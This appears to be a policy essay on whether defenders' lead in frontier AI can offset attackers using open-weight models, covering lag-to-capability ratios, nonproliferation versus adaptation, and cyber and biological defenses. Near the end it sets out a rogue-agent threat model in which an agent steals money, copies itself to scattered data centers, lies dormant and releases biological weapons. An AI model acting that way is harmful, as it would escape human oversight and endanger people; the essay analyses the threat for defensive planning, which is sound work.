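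Defenders can download the same open-weight model that a rogue agent runs on. But the world's total AI capability protects people only if someone organizes it for defense. A rogue agent has to outmatch only the AI systems guarding its targets, not all the AI systems in the world.

In sections 32.3 and 32.5, Drexler proposes preparing with very large margins. The simulated contests between attackers and defenders would use assumptions that favor the attackers but give the defenders far more resources. Surveillance would then set an upper limit on what each untrusted party could physically do, and builders would design the protection to exceed that limit. An agent that can design a pathogen still needs a laboratory to make it, so limiting its equipment may work even if it is cleverer than its guards. Drexler warns that crude versions of these measures might require severe restrictions on people's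 physical resources.

He also notes that some defenses hold no matter how intelligent the attacker is. For example, programmers have mathematically proved security properties of a small operating system called seL4. Such a proof covers only the specified properties, however, and assumes that the hardware works as described.

### Turning the lag into a ratio

If the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months and outsiders trail by L months, the frontier's time horizon is longer than the outsiders' by a factor of

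ratio = 2^(L/D)

The 1.74 calculated earlier from Mozilla's figures is one example. Other doubling times give very different ratios for the same lag:

| Doubling time | 4.4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 4.7 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 months | 4.6 | 11 | 64 |

The 8-month and 4.7-month figures are AISI's November 2025 and February 2026 estimates for hacking tasks, as reported by Help Net Security. The two-month figure is hypothetical. Reaching it from Mozilla's 5.5 months would take somewhat more than the doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic.

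Faster progress therefore raises the ratio without giving defenders more time, and protections take time to install. Suppose defenders design a protection with the best model available and need u months to put it in place. By then that model is u months old, while outsiders have a model L months behind the new frontier. The designer's time horizon is longer than the attacker's by a factor of 2^((L − u)/D). With a lag of 4.4 months, this gives:

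| Time to install the protection | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| 4.4 months | 1 | 1 |
| 12 months | 0.38 | 0.07 |

A browser maker that ships repairs within two months gains from faster progress. At the slower pace, a power company that needs a year to make repairs would face agents that can handle tasks 2.6 times as long as its designers' model could. At the faster pace, those tasks would be 14 times as long. The company could still be safe if its protection didn't depend on outthinking the attacker, as with a proof or a manual switch.

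A lead in task length also doesn't translate directly into a lead in power. Mozilla points out that both kinds of model can do tasks under about eight hours and neither can do tasks past twelve, so the lead matters only for tasks between those lengths. If an attack takes six hours of skilled work, outsiders' agents can already do it, even if someone else has a better model.

Even between those limits, repeated attempts can make up for some of the difference. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. On a twelve-hour task, a model with a twelve-hour time horizon succeeds 50% of the time, and one with a 6.9-hour horizon succeeds about 37% of the time. With three independent attempts, the weaker model has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once.

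### Preventing access or preparing for it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, makes the best-known case for keeping dangerous AI away from outsiders. They would let a technology spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI for biological weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure in the second group. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen, and infrastructure operators may leave software unpatched for years because they can't interrupt service or the supplier has gone out of business.

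Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a policy they call nonproliferation, which borrows from the control of nuclear materials. Governments would license sales of AI chips and track them. The chips could check their location and stop working if smuggled abroad. Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and insiders, and countries would agree never to publish the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills. The policy doesn't try to keep models from rival superpowers, which Hendrycks and his co-authors consider implausible. They think public release may be far more dangerous than theft by a superpower.

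Toner wrote her argument for adaptation buffers partly as a reply. She distinguishes controls on the frontier from controls on a fixed level of ability. The frontier always needs enormous computing clusters, so governments can monitor it. A fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to reach every year. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that nuclear controls were enforceable, at enormous cost, because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

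The falling cost of computing supports Toner on this point, since an open-weight agent can already run on one server, which is too small for chip tracking to catch reliably. But the two positions are closer than they look, because Toner supports limited delays herself and has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to prevent access indefinitely, and falling costs undermine that goal rather than a short delay.

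Toner's alternative depends on people using the delay. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, proposed reducing the harm AI does at a given level of spread, because limiting the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, warn that a delay can hide a problem. They compare such a delay to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept infections low for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people were vaccinated and the vaccines were less potent than Western ones.

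They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that work in a hospital or water utility, and send engineers to install them. One American program is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. Most small organizations have no such help, and a head start for Microsoft does little for a utility that has to shut down to install Microsoft's updates.

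The evidence from Project Glasswing is mixed. Aspen Digital concluded that Mythos Preview and other new models had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Mosk found that repairs kept pace, but this finding covers only disclosed flaws. Partners disclosed an estimated 470 extra flaws a month, a small share of the more than 10,000 serious flaws they had found by June. Repair could therefore still be the bottleneck for flaws that remain secret.

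Mosk also looked at the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure. For partners' flaws, this share fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, relative to Chinese companies' flaws. Mosk calls this suggestive, because only thirteen companies had access. The number of partners' flaws that were exploited did not change relative to other large companies, so the share apparently fell because partners disclosed many flaws that attackers weren't using. The extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, but there is no sign yet that they reduced the number of attacks.

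The head start also seems to have helped some excluded companies. Outside researchers who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

### Attackers need only one success

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives a common objection to relying on a lead, which is that attackers need only one working exploit while defenders must guard against every threat. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools, because an attack that fails against one system may succeed against another.

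A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and fix each one first with probability d. If the two searches are independent, attackers can expect to have 100 × a × (1 − d) flaws to use:

| Attackers find | Defenders fix first | Flaws left for attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | Nearly 100% |
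| 50% | 50% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

When AI improves for both sides, it helps attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders have found nearly all the flaws. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes their work. A lead over attackers helps defenders further, but even when defenders have fixed 99% of the flaws, an attacker who needs only one still has a 39% chance of finding one that remains.

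That chance would be much lower if the searches weren't independent. The programmer antirez argues that a weaker model will never find some flaws however long it searches. His example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A model can recognize this flaw only by connecting several weaknesses that look harmless alone. When he tried a smaller open-weight model, it reported suspicious code but didn't work out how the weaknesses combined. If weaker models find only a subset of what stronger ones find, defenders who finish searching with the stronger model leave nothing for attackers with weaker models to find. This is the best argument that a lead could be enough for software, though antirez bases it on a single flaw.

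Once an attacker is inside a network, the advantage can also shift to the defenders, who then need to detect the intruder only once. An intruder who must complete 32 steps, with a 5% risk of detection at each, has only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents at attack and defense in 23 matches. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers gained access in 28.3%. But the defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the machine's services running, and to 15.2% when they had to keep every intruder out as well. Neither lower rate differed significantly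 from the attackers' rate.

This doesn't show that attack and defense are evenly matched, because the sample was small and the strictest measure counts a defender as failing if it patched nothing, even when no attacker got in. Attackers failed to get into about 72% of the machines. Both sides also used the same model, so the experiment is a baseline for equal agents, not a test of a lead. Rerunning it with defenders one model generation ahead would be more informative.

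Many attackers don't need to find new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that there are already more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Cheap agents would give them that capacity, so poorly protected organizations could suffer more break-ins even if frontier models found every new flaw first.

### More computing power for defense

Defenders can also use more computing power than outsiders, most of whom have far fewer chips than large companies and governments. In AISI's network test, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (dbreunig, 2026) concludes from this that defenders must use more tokens to find flaws than attackers use to exploit them. Users of open-source software can share that work, since one repair protects them all.

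The post puts the cost at $12,500 per attempt, but it counts every token at the output price, including text that the model only rereads. A more realistic figure is about $425, based on AISI's $85 for a run of the same length with Claude Opus 4.6, whose list price was a fifth of Mythos Preview's. At the lower cost, more defenders can afford thorough searches, but attacks are cheaper too.

Defenders can lose a large advantage in total computing when they have to spread it across many programs. Suppose they have 1,000 times as much computing as an attacker. If they must divide it equally among 10,000 programs, the attacker can concentrate on one and use ten times as much computing on it as the defenders do. If everyone relies on the same 100 components, the defenders can use ten times as much on each as the attacker has in total. Standardizing on fewer, better-tested components would therefore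 preserve more of the defenders' advantage, though a flaw in one would affect more people.

More computing also stops helping once a model has found every flaw it can recognize. Antirez expects better models and faster access to them to matter more than the number of chips. And more computing doesn't speed up the manufacture of replacement power transformers or get hospitals to install updates.

### Attacks that nobody can undo

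The value of a lead depends most on whether people can recover from a successful attack. Suppose outsiders make 50 attempts and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one. If one company loses some data each time an attack succeeds, the defenses prevent about 99% of the harm, but if any success would start a catastrophic pandemic, the chance of one is still 39%.

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think a few weeks may have been enough for software companies to deal with Mythos Preview. Biological defenses take much longer, because people have to develop vaccines, build infrastructure and stockpile equipment. A frontier model might design a vaccine in a day, but testing it, making billions of doses and distributing them would take months, during which the disease would spread.

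Some of the most useful biological defenses don't require a lead in AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can monitor wastewater for new pathogens. A good mask filters out a virus whether a person or an AI designed it. These measures have to be in place before outsiders' agents can carry out an attack, so whether they are ready in time depends on how many months outsiders lag behind and how early people start, rather than on the capability ratio. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend preparing before a model with the dangerous ability exists.

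A rogue agent could cause both kinds of harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine someone releasing a capable agent without safeguards. It steals money, copies itself to scattered data centers, takes control of robots and uses them to release biological weapons. They write that after even one such release "there may be no wrestling back control."

A lead would help defenders in most steps of that story. With better agents, they could trace the stolen money, find many of the copies and fix the flaws the agent exploited. Drexler's point about superpowers applies here, because the agent would face opponents at least as capable as itself. But the agent's builder could replace its model with each new open-weight release, so it would stay only a few months behind. Copies could also lie dormant on private hardware until defenders made a mistake.

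A lead in AI might not be enough to stop the last step of an attack. If a weaker agent can obtain and release a pathogen, defenders with a much stronger agent can only respond afterward. Toner thinks adaptation may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also doubts that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because they lack experience with opponents more capable than themselves. For catastrophic attacks, the physical measures in Drexler's plan therefore matter more than the size of the lead.

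### When a lead threatens rivals

If a larger lead is safer, defenders might try to make theirs as large as possible, but a large lead could itself give somebody the kind of superpower that Drexler hoped nobody would have. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubled every two months, a group a year ahead could handle tasks 64 times as long as its rivals could.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rival states to sabotage an AI project before it reaches that point. They might corrupt its training data, attack its cooling systems or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centers. Even purely defensive preparations can look threatening, because a country that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 partly for that reason. Drexler mentions this security dilemma but sets aside how governments would perceive his defenses.

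An authoritarian government could also hold the lead. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei's main concern is that such governments will build more powerful models than the United States.

Sharing the defenses might make a lead less threatening to rival countries. Defenders could give them software repairs, vaccine designs and screening tools without giving them the frontier model. They would have less reason to sabotage a project that also protected them, although they would still have to trust its owner not to use the model for attack.
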